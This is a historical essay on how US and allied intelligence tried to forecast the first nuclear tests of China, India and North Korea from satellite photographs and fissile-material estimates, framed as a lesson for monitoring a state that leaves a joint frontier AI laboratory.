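# Intelligence warning before the first nuclear tests of China, India and North Korea, and what it implies for detecting an independent AI programme

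## Three first tests and what outside governments were trying to predict

China became the fifth state to openly test a nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. India became the sixth on 18 May 1974, and North Korea became the eighth and most recent on 9 October 2006. In the years before each test, other governments, above all the United States, tried to work out whether and when it would happen. They wanted warning, meaning information that reaches decision-makers before an event and is early and firm enough to act on. A government with warning of a test can press the country not to go ahead, prepare its allies for the news, or consider force. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) recounts that President Kennedy's officials considered military action against China's nuclear sites. In April 1964 the State Department argued against an attack partly because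 it might miss installations that American intelligence had not found.

The same problem could arise with artificial intelligence. Under some proposals, several states would build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems together in a joint laboratory. If a member left and started its own frontier programme, the others would have to judge from outside what it could build, what its leaders had decided and how soon they would succeed. The nuclear cases help because officials wrote down their forecasts before the tests, and the outcomes are now known. All three countries had also learned a good deal from foreign partners, and China and North Korea took part in an international laboratory, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow.

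### The three programmes and their foreign helpers

Soviet nuclear help to China began in 1954 with peaceful research. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, attributes its later growth to Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao Zedong's support against rivals in Moscow. In return, Khrushchev agreed in October 1957 to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, equipment for enriching uranium and advice on a test site. He regretted the agreement after Mao shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, in the summer of 1958 without consulting him. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership sent China a letter suspending delivery of the bomb model, and by 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home with many of the blueprints. Nine of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised were complete.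 China continued alone under the code name 596, for the year and month of the letter, and set off a uranium device on a tower at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. Its yield was 22 kilotons (the energy of 22,000 tons of TNT) according to *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test*, and 25 according to *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation*.

Canada and the United States helped India. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor and paid $9.5 million of its roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid, according to *Exporting Disaster*. The United States supplied the heavy water to run it, and the reactor was named CIRUS, for Canada-India-Reactor-United States. It started up in July 1960. The deal predated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, so Canada relied on an Indian assurance of peaceful use, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) notes. The countries later disagreed over what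 counted as "peaceful". American diplomats told India in October 1970 that nobody could tell a "peaceful nuclear explosion" from a weapons test, and the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India exploded a plutonium device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it peaceful. Indian officials claimed a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. Canada cut off reactor fuel and equipment only after the test, so India's break with its supplier came after its first test, unlike China's.

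North Korea signed a research agreement with Moscow in March 1956 and joined the Dubna institute at about the same time. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, also asked for bombs, but the Soviet Union refused, according to a South Korean specialist interviewed in Greenlees's *North Korea's half century quest for nukes*. The Soviets did provide training, a research centre at Yongbyon, which opened in 1964, and a small research reactor the year after. They supplied reactor fuel until 1990, one of the engineers who built the centre told The Moscow Times. The reactor that mattered for the bomb was a later one of North Korea's own. It could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, and American satellites were tracking it in the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the research arm of the US Congress. A dispute with Washington led up to the test. North Korea had frozen plutonium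 production for eight years under a deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, but in 2002 it ended the freeze and expelled the international inspectors. It conducted the test underground near P'unggye, in the north-east. The yield was less than one kiloton, though North Korean officials had reportedly told the Chinese to expect four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Test*.

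### Two routes to a bomb

In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. Few materials sustain this chain reaction fast enough to explode. Bomb-makers use two, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, together called fissile material. Countries get them in quite different ways.

Plutonium is made in reactors. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction but turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons in a running reactor. After some months, operators remove the fuel, dissolve it and chemically separate the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. A reactor run for this purpose is called a production reactor, but a "research" reactor can do the same job, as CIRUS did. India separated the plutonium from CIRUS fuel at a plant it opened in 1964 at Trombay, near Bombay.

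Uranium for a bomb is made in an enrichment plant, without a reactor. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs a far higher share, typically about 90 per cent. In gaseous diffusion, engineers turn the uranium into a gas and pump it through porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each pass raises the share very little, so a plant repeats the process through a long chain of stages. Centrifuges use the same small difference in weight by spinning the gas at great speed. China used uranium from a diffusion plant at Lanzhou for its first test. North Korea's 2006 device probably used plutonium, though the United States had also accused the country of enriching uranium.

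An outsider who sees one route and overlooks the other can therefore get the date wrong even if the reasoning is sound. Fuel has to sit in a reactor and then be reprocessed, so an analyst who knows when the reactor started can estimate the earliest date for a plutonium bomb. But the country could have a uranium bomb before then if it has a working enrichment plant somewhere else.

### Four requirements and four questions

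A first test requires fissile material, a device, a site and a decision by the country's leaders. The fissile material is the slowest and most expensive of these to obtain. The device is usually a shell of conventional explosive that squeezes the fissile core evenly from all sides, and engineers can design it and test its explosives while they wait for the material. The site needs a tower or a shaft, instruments, and enough empty land around it. Leaders may reach the decision in stages. George Perkovich, a historian of the Indian programme quoted by the National Security Archive, conjectures that support in principle had solidified by late 1971, that concentrated work on the components began in the spring of 1972, and that Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, approved the final preparations that September, 20 months before the test.

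Intelligence analysts distinguish between capability, what a country could do, and intention, what its leaders have decided to do. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes how American analysts assessed both in India. For capability, they counted reactors, uranium, heavy water and separation plants, and looked at which aircraft could carry a bomb. For intention, they studied the careers and opinions of the politicians and scientists in charge, the pressures on the government at home, and the threats from China and Pakistan. In a December 1965 article, the CIA judged that India's facilities would let it start a weapons programme at any time, but that its government had probably not yet decided to.

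A forecaster of a first test has to judge whether a country can test, whether it has decided to, when it will, and with what material. The date is the hardest to predict because it depends on which requirement the country meets last, and this differed from case to case. American officials had little doubt that Mao wanted the bomb, but they lacked a good picture of Chinese reactors and plants, and the date depended on when the material would be ready. India had the material years ahead, and the date depended on what Gandhi would do, which very few people knew. North Korea's government announced in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni 2006) reports that by then the country might have had plutonium for six or eight bombs, on top of the one or two that many analysts had credited it with before 2002. The open questions were whether it had built a device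 that worked and whether it would risk testing it.

Forecasting a test is also a narrower task than forecasting a bomb. Richelson dates Israel's arrival as a nuclear power to 1966, without a test, so an analyst watching only for an explosion would have missed it.

### How the forecasts were written

The most formal American forecast is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgement of all the United States intelligence agencies. A Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) is an NIE written quickly to answer one urgent question. In the 1960s a board at the CIA drafted the text, representatives of the other agencies argued over it, and the heads of the agencies settled it at a meeting of the U.S. Intelligence Board. An agency that still disagreed could record its dissent.

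The need for agreement among agencies could keep an estimate from being issued or weaken its wording. In late 1962 the State Department asked for an SNIE on China's programme. The drafters thought a first test more likely to come some years after 1963. The Air Force, the only agency to get the date right, dissented and expected it in 1963 or 1964. The Intelligence Board left the paper in draft to await further evidence, and it was never issued. In July 1963 Richard Ewing, a State Department analyst, objected to a paragraph in the next SNIE on China, in which the board expected Chinese leaders to react rationally to having the bomb but did not exclude some radical new course. Ewing called this a "saving" paragraph, included so that the drafters could later claim they had given warning. According to Burr, some version of it survived. Anyone scoring these estimates for accuracy has to decide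 how much credit to give such sentences.

Ewing worked for the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), the State Department's own analysts. INR reads what embassies and the other agencies collect, since it has no spies or satellites of its own. It takes part in the joint estimates but also writes separately to the Secretary of State, so its papers are a useful check on those estimates. Technical questions about foreign nuclear programmes went to the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which drew on several agencies and reported to the Intelligence Board. In 1961 the committee listed what it wanted to know about India. The State Department sent the list to posts in Europe as well as South Asia, because India was buying its technology in Europe.

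Britain's counterpart to the NIE is the assessment that the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) produces for ministers, which the heads of the British intelligence agencies agree with officials from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The British and American governments compared notes, so agreement between their assessments is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately. When their diplomats discussed India in September 1972, for example, the American position, which followed an SNIE from August, was close to the JIC's.

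### The usual verdict, and whose documents it rests on

The documents qualify, for China and India, the usual summary of the three cases, which is that outsiders forecast China's test accurately, were surprised by India's, and disputed North Korea's progress until it tested. The last formal American estimate before China's test, a Special National Intelligence Estimate of August 1964, put the test after the end of that year. American analysts had also expected a plutonium device, but China tested a uranium one. The analysts surprised by India's test had known for years that India could build a device, and in 1972 had put the chances of a decision to test at "roughly even".

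Nearly all of this evidence is American. Researchers in the United States can request government papers under the Freedom of Information Act and appeal refusals. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has done so for decades, and Burr and Richelson both compiled their collections there. Other governments' forecasts tend to survive where an American diplomat wrote them down. The Canadian, British and Japanese views of India in the Archive's collection come from State Department cables, and the Soviet view of China's timing in September 1964 comes from a remark by the Soviet ambassador to an American colleague. Work in other archives fills some of the gaps. Shen and Xia show what the Soviet Union, which helped China, knew of the programme from the inside, and a Wilson Center notice, *CWIHP publishes Working Paper #53*, announces a similar study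 of North Korea from Russian and Hungarian files. Neither provides a set of Soviet estimates that could be scored against the American ones.

When officials censor the American records, they most readily cut how they knew things, so a reader can often see what analysts concluded but not the photograph or informant's report behind it. When Richelson published the official review of the failure to predict India's test in 2006, censors had removed all 15 pages of its body. The fuller version of 2011 still lacked the discussion of satellite photography. The Atomic Energy Commission analysis of the first Chinese test that Burr published in the China collection of 2014 revealed little except that the device worked by implosion.

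The gap is wider for North Korea. Much of the citable material comes from public statements, press reports and papers written for Congress. Nikitin (2013), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, still found little detailed open information about the country's production capabilities more than six years after the test. This makes the three verdicts hard to compare. The verdict of "disputed" may reflect North Korea's programme itself, or only the fact that the agreed estimates are still secret. China's programme in 1964 might have looked much the same to someone who had only the newspapers of the day. Intelligence failures are also better documented than successes. The missed Indian test led to an official post-mortem on why intelligence had not foreseen it, but there is no equivalent for the many years in which analysts correctly expected no test.

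## What aerial and satellite photographs showed before each test

Photographs gave American analysts their best evidence about China's test site in 1964, and they prompted the alarms about North Korea in 2005 and 2006. They added almost nothing to the forecasts about India, although American satellites had taken some. How much a photograph can show depends heavily on how a country tests. China detonated its first device on a tower in open desert, while India and North Korea buried theirs.

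### The cameras over China

In the early 1960s the United States photographed China from satellites and from the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of most fighters. Pilots from Taiwan flew U-2s over the mainland under American sponsorship, and U-2s also operated from India between 1962 and 1967, according to the National Security Archive. A U-2 could photograph a chosen place in detail, but the Chinese could shoot it down, as they did over southern China in July 1964.

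Satellites carried no such risk. One frame from a Corona satellite covered thousands of square miles, so Corona was good for finding unknown sites. From July 1963 the United States also had Gambit, which photographed only about 120 square nautical miles at a time but could at first pick out details about four feet across, according to the National Security Archive. Neither system provided continuous coverage. Gambit flew 38 missions of one to eight days in its first four years, so even if every mission had lasted eight days, it would have been in orbit only about one day in five.

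When the agencies wrote an estimate of China's programme in April 1962, they already had satellite pictures and film from the Taiwanese flights. But the CIA did not know that a large installation at Lanzhou was a gaseous diffusion plant, according to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). In the spring of 1963, U-2 photographs confirmed a reactor at Baotou, in the north. By July the agencies had so much new material, "mainly from photography", that they concluded in the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) that China had begun a more ambitious weapons programme in the late 1950s than they had thought likely.

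The Baotou pictures also had an unhelpful effect. Burr points out that finding a reactor encouraged analysts to expect a plutonium device.

### Lop Nur in 1964

American analysts had watched the site near Lop Nur for two or three years before China's test, according to *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) by CIA director John McCone. For most of that time they only suspected that it was a nuclear test site. In April 1964 a photograph showed a tall tower there, and photographs taken between 6 and 9 August removed nearly all doubt.

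The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a special estimate the agencies agreed on 26 August, describes those photographs. They showed a 325-foot tower and, around it, a scar in the ground that formed about 60 per cent of a circle 19,600 feet across. Chinese crews were working on bunkers near the tower and on places for instruments at suitable distances. The analysts inferred from the layout that the Chinese wanted to measure both the device's performance and the explosion's effects on its surroundings. They judged from the site's appearance and the speed of the work that it could be ready "in two months or so". Two months from the date of the photographs would have been the second week of October, and China tested on 16 October.

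A day before the test, the CIA's office of scientific intelligence sent the agency's deputy director an updated description of the site. Chamberlain (1964) wrote in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the site was essentially complete. A double fence surrounded the tower, whose height he now put at 340 feet. Arcs for instruments lay 9,800, 16,000, 23,000 and 33,000 feet from the tower, and bunkers and platforms stood along straight lines running outwards from it. Two smaller towers, about 50 feet high, stood on the innermost arc.

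The radius of the innermost arc is exactly half the diameter of the August circle, so it must be the same feature, finished. In metric units the four arcs fall very close to 3, 5, 7 and 10 kilometres, which is presumably how Chinese surveyors set them out. The tower was 102 metres (335 feet) high, according to Space From Space's *Declassified Spy Satellite Images of Cold War Nuclear Test Sites*, a blog that reproduces the old frames, so both American measurements were within ten feet. In a frame of 25 September the tower's shadow is clearer than the tower itself. An interpreter who knows when the picture was taken can calculate the tower's height by multiplying the shadow's length by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon.

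Chamberlain also knew that flights to and from the area had been frequent during construction, had stopped when the site was essentially complete, and had resumed in late September. He could not tell whether the Chinese had put instruments on the platforms, which engineers would not want to do more than a few weeks before a test because the equipment was too delicate to leave in the desert. His office also restudied the reactor site at Baotou and found that the Chinese had installed its power circuits by March 1963. That weakened the August judgement that the reactor had probably not started until early 1964. He no longer stood by the August forecast, and wrote that a test could come at any time.

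In September McCone proposed sending a U-2 to photograph the last stages of construction at Lop Nur. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, replied that knowing the precise date of the test would not help him, since the test was inevitable and he knew of nothing he would do differently. McCone thought that with a date the government could, for example, approach the Soviet Union privately or prepare its allies. President Johnson approved a flight from Takhli, in Thailand, but his advisers discussed it again on 5 October. McCone showed them pictures from a Corona satellite and conceded that he could not recommend the flight unless the date was important to the president and Rusk. The plane would have had to fly to the limit of its range and cross Burma and India. A few days later the CIA told its Taipei station that the flight had been cancelled mainly because of the risk of an incident in the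 month before the presidential election, and partly because satellite evidence had made the flight less important.

Officials used the satellite evidence to warn others before the test. McCone said afterwards that in mid-September he had told eight Western European heads of government to expect a test within 30 to 60 days, because the site was nearly finished. That could be hindsight, but his note of 13 September records that he told Rusk the state of the site and some clandestine reports pointed to an imminent test. On 29 September Rusk announced publicly that China might soon explode a device. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, wrote on the day of the test that new information about the site had prompted the statement, which had "pretty well prepared the world". The photographs therefore gave leaders useful warning even though the formal estimate, which relied on an argument about plutonium,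 still pointed to 1965 or later.

### Why a shaft shows less than a tower

A test on a tower takes up a large area in plain view. Engineers measure the explosion in the open air, so they need instruments at set distances in several directions, with tracks to reach them and bunkers to protect the recorders. Lop Nur was laid out this way, in a circle six kilometres wide with a tower in the middle. Such a layout has few other uses, and it included almost everything that identified the site.

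For an underground test, a crew digs a vertical shaft or a horizontal tunnel, places the device at the far end, runs cables from it to recording equipment outside, and fills the hole to keep in gas and debris. Photographs from above can show the entrance, a heap of rock, huts and vehicles, but a mine, a well or a military bunker can look much the same. Arthur Brown, who headed the CIA's operations in Asia until early 2005, said North Korea had "hundreds, thousands of holes in the ground" with unknown contents (Jehl and Sanger, 2005, *North Korea Nuclear Goals*). In 1998, for example, the United States demanded access to a huge North Korean underground site that a military intelligence agency believed to be a nuclear reactor. American inspectors found it empty and the wrong shape for a reactor.

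The most telling steps, laying the cables and filling the hole, also come late. An analyst who sees only the digging learns that a test is possible at some point, and there may be only a few weeks in which to photograph the later steps. Arms Control Wonk (2005) notes that testing underground makes the explosion much harder for the tester to measure, but also denies foreign governments the radioactive debris they would otherwise collect and analyse, although some may leak out.

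### The Indian photographs nobody studied

Before the Indian test, American analysts specifically requested photographs from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites. Specialists at a separate organisation, the National Photographic Interpretation Center, examined the film only when asked, and none of the analysts asked them to, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's official post-mortem, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974). The post-mortem called this "a weakness in the imagery requirements system". India's shaft at Pokhran would have been hard to recognise even if the interpreters had looked for it.

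In a note published with the report, an archivist takes this to mean that the satellites had photographed the Thar Desert, where Pokhran lies, and that the interpreters could have searched the film for suspicious activity. That is a reasonable reading, but without the censored pages nobody outside government can say whether the shaft was visible on the film. An interpreter might have seen some digging in a desert and thought little of it. American agencies missed India's preparations again in 1998, when India took care to hide them. The comparison between China and India is a poor measure of how well satellites could spot an underground test in 1974, because the interpreters measured the Lop Nur site repeatedly over six months but did not look at Pokhran.

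### Kilju and Punggye-ri

North Korea's test site, now usually called Punggye-ri, lies in the mountains of the north-east. Reporters called it Kilju in 2005, after a town more than 20 miles to the south, and P'unggye-yok in 2006. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Nuke Test Site* (2006) concluded that the two were probably the same place. According to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Underground Facilities* (2005), the head of South Korean intelligence told lawmakers that the South Korean and American governments had been watching a tunnel there since the late 1990s without establishing its purpose.

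American satellites recorded bursts of work there in 2004 and again in January 2005. The biggest alarm came that spring. On 6 May, *U.S. Cites Signs of Korean Steps to Nuclear Test* (Sanger and Broad, 2005) described satellite photographs that seemed to show rapid, extensive preparations, including a stand for spectators. According to a Guardian report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, workers had dug into the mountain and were now taking rock and building materials back inside, possibly to contain an explosion. An American official quoted in the NZ Herald thought he was looking at "everything needed to test". The tunnel resembled one that Pakistan had used in 1998.

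In late May, officials who had described the stand to reporters began to back away from the claim, which had never appeared in a formal assessment. One senior official told Jehl and Sanger that he believed someone had misinterpreted an image as part of the suspected site. The claim came from raw intelligence and had apparently missed the checks by several agencies that formal reports receive. Some officials had also been primed to look for a stand, because in 1998 they had failed to foresee a North Korean missile test and found afterwards that they had overlooked the building of a stand. The South Korean intelligence chief dismissed both the stand and the reported tunnelling as signs of a test, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korean Capabilities Remain Unclear*.

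Analysts agreed that people were digging at the site but disagreed about how unusual the digging was. White House and Pentagon officials, and some experts at the Energy Department, called the level of activity unprecedented. The CIA and the State Department thought it was high but within the previous year's range. Nobody had a reliable baseline for judging the rate of work on a tunnel whose purpose was unknown. At Lop Nur, by contrast, analysts could compare the unfinished circle with the finished site they expected to see.

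North Korea also knew that satellites were overhead, so the activity might have been staged. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the evidence circumstantial and thought the activity could easily be part of a calculated attempt to make the programme look more mature than it was. One government expert on nuclear testing told Jehl and Sanger that the refilling of the tunnel looked like final preparations, but that on balance he judged it a ruse. Digging and refilling a tunnel was "a small investment", he said, for a predictable American reaction. A tower test would have been harder to fake, because a convincing imitation of Lop Nur would have required building most of the site, while an underground site needs only a tunnel and some trucks. No test followed in 2005, and by July the activity had died down. Officials had three explanations: the site had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, a bomb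 was already in place, or the North Koreans had achieved the deception they wanted.

In August 2006 a senior military official told ABC News that an American intelligence agency had seen "suspicious vehicle movement" at the site and the unloading of large reels of cable outside the underground facility, according to *N. Korea Appears to Be Preparing for Nuclear Test* (2006). Cable can connect a buried device to instruments outside. The Nautilus Institute's press digest, *NAPSNet Daily Report Monday, August 21, 2006* (2006), reported that CNN's sources described the change as minor and could draw no firm conclusion from it. South Korea's unification minister was not aware of any new evidence, and a senior American official told Reuters, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that he had none to support the report. Their caution was understandable after the previous year's false alarm.

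North Korea tested on 9 October 2006. Four days later the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that also follows nuclear weapons, released a commercial satellite picture of the area taken on 7 October. NRDC (2006) found little activity and no significant changes to buildings and roads since a picture from February 2005. The one difference was that an excavation, muddy and cluttered in 2005, now looked tidy and finished. The group concluded that North Korea had probably not rushed the test. It chose which site to compare after the test, using an earthquake reading with a six-mile margin of error, so it may not have had the right tunnel. Even so, anyone who saw the picture on 8 October and expected a busy site before a test would have been wrongly reassured.

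In hindsight the cable was the best clue, because it distinguished North Korea's real test preparations from the false alarms, which the digging did not. In May 2005 experts noted that there was no electronic equipment for a test, according to AsiaNews' *Pyongyang is preparing a nuclear test, US claims*, and North Korea did not test. The cable arrived in August 2006, about two months before the test. In January 2007 South Korean officials saw vehicles and people moving near the site but no cables or monitors, according to Dawn's *Activity spotted at N Korea N test site*, and North Korea did not test again until 2009. But these are only three episodes, all reported by unnamed officials, and a government could also lay out cable as a bluff.

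### What the photographs could not settle

In these cases, photographs could show that a country was building something and how quickly. Where the layout was distinctive, as at Lop Nur, they could also show when the site would be ready. They could not show what bomb material the country had, whether it had a finished device or whether its leaders had decided to test it.

In August 1964 the agencies admitted that it was "incongruous" for China to bring a test site so close to readiness without having a device nearly ready, but they gave plausible reasons why it might have done so. Lop Nur was remote and had poor transport, so the Chinese would start early, and their leaders would not want the site to cause a last-minute delay. The agencies also said that China had a record of uneven projects, citing a possible weapons complex near Koko Nor that seemed more elaborate than China's abilities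 justified. But the size of that complex could equally have meant that the analysts were underrating those abilities, and the photographs did not favour either reading.

Production of the bomb material was even harder to judge from photographs, because it took place inside buildings, some of which the cameras might have missed. The agencies had photographed the surroundings of nearly every place where they had indications of atomic work, but only about half of the places where the terrain would suit a reactor. The day after the test, McCone, the CIA's director, told the National Security Council that coverage of the area around Chongqing was unsatisfactory. The next evening the photographic interpreters gave him information in "sharp variance" with that, so even he was unsure what his own agencies had photographed. Clear photographs could also be hard to interpret. One suspected reactor near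 Yumen appeared not to be working in February 1964, but McCone allowed that its operators might have shut it down to change the fuel. The agencies had seen the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which made the uranium for the bomb, but they thought it was unfinished and ruled it out as the source.

Photographs reveal even less about a government's decision to test. In 2005 the CIA doubted that North Korea would test soon, partly because a test would anger China and leave North Korea with no stronger threat to make. The satellite pictures fitted both that view and its opposite. Much the same was true in the autumn of 2006, until North Korea announced on 3 October that it would test. The announcement gave no date, and *North Korea Likely to Test Nukes by Year's End* (ABC News, 2006) quoted a senior official as saying that the test could come "with little or no warning". Officials also said they did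 not know for certain where it would take place. North Korea tested six days after the announcement.

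## Estimates of how much bomb material each country had, and what the explosions revealed

Analysts estimated a country's stock of plutonium or enriched uranium from what they knew about its reactors and plants. In August 1964 the American agencies gave such an estimate more weight than the nearly finished test site at Lop Nur, and the estimate was wrong. China's first explosion gave them better evidence, because a bomb scatters some of its material into the air.

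### From a reactor to a number of bombs

To estimate plutonium, analysts find the reactor, work out when it started, estimate its power, and add the time the country needs to turn used fuel into a device.

Analysts usually infer a reactor's start date from indirect signs. Operators cannot run a reactor before it has an electricity supply and cooling, and they are unlikely to run it while builders are still working around it. Photographs taken months apart can therefore give an earliest and a latest date, though the gap may be a year or more.

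Power means heat, measured in megawatts, because a reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat it gives off. In the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, an analyst recalls counting the cooling towers at Soviet reactors near Tomsk. They resembled those at a power station in the city, which he knew from Russian technical literature removed 200 to 220 megawatts of heat each. Interpreters also compared satellite pictures of foreign reactors with the American reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, according to the National Security Archive.

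A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day (one megawatt of heat for one day). A 40-megawatt reactor that runs at full power for 250 days in a year therefore makes about 9 kilograms (40 × 250 × 0.9 = 9,000 grams).

The physics supports the figure of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. Splitting about 1.05 grams of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, and for each atom that splits, slightly less than one atom of uranium-238 turns into plutonium. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) ("Chicom" meant Chinese Communist) estimated that a reactor of 30 to 40 megawatts could make 10 to 12 kilograms a year. At 0.9 grams, such a reactor would make 10 to 13 kilograms if it never stopped, but only 7 to 9 if it ran for 250 days, so the two figures agree only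 if the agency assumed hardly any stoppages. The number of operating days matters as much as the reactor's power, and outsiders usually know less about it.

The first American plutonium bombs used about 6 kilograms each. The IAEA, which allows for losses in manufacture, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one. So 9 kilograms a year is enough for about one bomb a year.

### The Baotou clock

In July 1963 the American agencies applied this method to Baotou, in an estimate that the State Department later published. Photographs of a heavily guarded installation there showed what they took to be a small plutonium reactor and buildings for separating the plutonium and working the metal. They put the reactor's power at about 30 megawatts, enough for one or at most two crude weapons a year, and thought it could not have started before early 1962. They allowed one year to irradiate the fuel, and another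 9 to 12 months to cool it, separate the plutonium and build a device. That made early 1964 the earliest date for a test. If the Chinese had a normal number of difficulties, the agencies expected the test in late 1964 or 1965.

A year later the same reasoning gave a later date. Photographs from September 1963 showed builders still at work around the supposed reactor, and by March 1964 they had apparently finished the main construction. In an estimate that the CIA submitted in August 1964, the agencies concluded that the reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest and more probably in early 1964. They now allowed at least 18 months, and more likely two years, between start-up and a device. They therefore put the earliest possible test in mid-1965, which was their main reason for expecting none before the end of 1964.

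A forecast of this kind is accurate only if its start date is right. Chamberlain found that the site had its power circuits by March 1963, which removed the basis for the argument, because 18 months from then is September 1964.

The agencies had also thought it unlikely but not impossible that China had another reactor they had not seen. The Soviet Union might have begun a large water-cooled one under the 1957 agreement, at about the same time as the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Soviet engineers could hardly have finished it before they left in 1960, but the Chinese might have completed it by 1962 or 1963, in time to provide plutonium for a test in 1964. The United States had not photographed parts of Sichuan that would have suited such a reactor.

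China had no working production reactor in 1964. The Baotou site was a factory for nuclear fuel components and made uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate chemical on the way to enriched uranium, according to the National Security Archive. The trade website Atomic-Energy.ru says production began in December 1962 and that the plant makes fuel rods for reactors elsewhere and does not handle separated plutonium. Burr's 2014 commentary still describes a small power reactor at Baotou. But *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017), which draws on Chinese publications, counts only two plutonium production reactors in the country's history, neither of them at Baotou. The first, at Jiuquan in the north-west, started up on 20 October 1966, two years after the test, according to *China's Historical Plutonium Production*. The complex near Yumen where American analysts had suspected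 a reactor was Jiuquan, so they had the right site, but its reactor was not yet running.

The 1963 estimate contained a clue to the mistake. The agencies believed that the Baotou reactor was air-cooled but noted that they knew of no Soviet work on such reactors, which should have seemed odd in a programme the Soviet Union had helped to design. They explained this by pointing out that Britain and France had built air-cooled reactors, that much of the data was public, and that the design was simple. Because an air-cooled reactor needs no cooling towers or river, the analysts had no reason to look for the external features that would normally have confirmed a reactor and shown its power.

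### The Lanzhou plant

American analysts correctly identified the plant at Lanzhou as a gaseous diffusion plant of Soviet design, but they misjudged what it could do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, they thought the main building, which measured roughly 1,900 by 150 feet, could hold about 1,800 stages, and that producing weapons-grade uranium, which they took to be 93 per cent uranium-235, required about 4,000.

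The figure of 4,000 stages has a sound basis. A diffusion plant processes uranium as hexafluoride gas, whose molecules weigh 349 units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. One stage can multiply the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. That ratio is 0.0072 in natural uranium and 13.3 in uranium enriched to 93 per cent, about 1,850 times higher, so reaching it takes about 1,750 perfect stages. A plant with only that many would deliver nothing, because all the gas would have to keep circulating to hold the enrichment at the top. An efficient plant that delivers a product needs about twice as many stages, plus a few hundred to recover uranium-235 from the waste, for a total close to 4,000.

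On this reasoning, Lanzhou would need a second building. The analysts could see space for one inside the fence, and in the summer of 1963 there were some signs that work on it was beginning. They also checked the electricity supply, since diffusion uses a lot of power, and could see only two of the 38 transformers they expected beside the main building. They concluded that Lanzhou could not make weapons-grade uranium before 1966, and that 1968 or 1969 was more likely.

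According to Zhang, China did intend in 1956 to make plutonium first, because an enrichment plant would be expensive and use a lot of electricity. Its delegation decided to ask for an enrichment plant only after arriving in Moscow for talks. When the Soviet experts left in August 1960, the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was much further along than the reactor, so the ministry in charge suspended work on the reactor and made Lanzhou its top priority. American analysts still expected China to make plutonium first.

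Workers had installed all the machinery at Lanzhou by November 1962 and started the first part of it in April 1963. The plant began producing uranium enriched to 90 per cent on 14 January 1964. Burr puts this a few weeks earlier, in late 1963, but Zhang's date is more exact. A workshop at Jiuquan made the first bomb core in May, and the whole Lanzhou plant was running by July. When the agencies described Lanzhou as incomplete in August 1964, it had been making weapons-grade uranium for seven months.

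The plant's gas supply would have been even harder to spot. Moscow had refused to hand over the method for making hexafluoride, so the Chinese worked out a simplified one at a research institute outside Beijing. The two stoves in their pilot facility were each two metres high and less than half a metre wide. By October 1963 the facility had made 18.5 tonnes of hexafluoride, containing about 12.5 tonnes of uranium. China needed only enough uranium enriched to 90 per cent for the first core and a spare, and this supply could yield between 43 and 57 kilograms if the plant left 0.3 to 0.4 per cent uranium-235 in its waste.

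### What the Air Force collected

A nuclear bomb splits only part of its core. At a yield of around 20 kilotons, little more than a kilogram splits, and the rest vaporises and drifts away with the cloud as fine dust. An aircraft with a filter can catch some of this dust, and a laboratory can sort the atoms by mass to determine whether the bomb used uranium-235 or plutonium.

According to its official history, the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which monitored foreign tests, got its first alert of the Chinese explosion from seven stations that detected pressure waves in the atmosphere. Eleven of the 13 stations that monitored for the radio pulse from a nuclear explosion also detected it. The center estimated the yield at about 19 kilotons, while later accounts give 22 and 25. It flew 85 sorties between 16 October and 5 December, and aircraft from Yokota, Japan, brought back debris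 on more than 30 of them. They collected the best samples the day after the test, at about 30,000 feet. The debris showed that China had used highly enriched uranium, which startled American officials, according to Burr.

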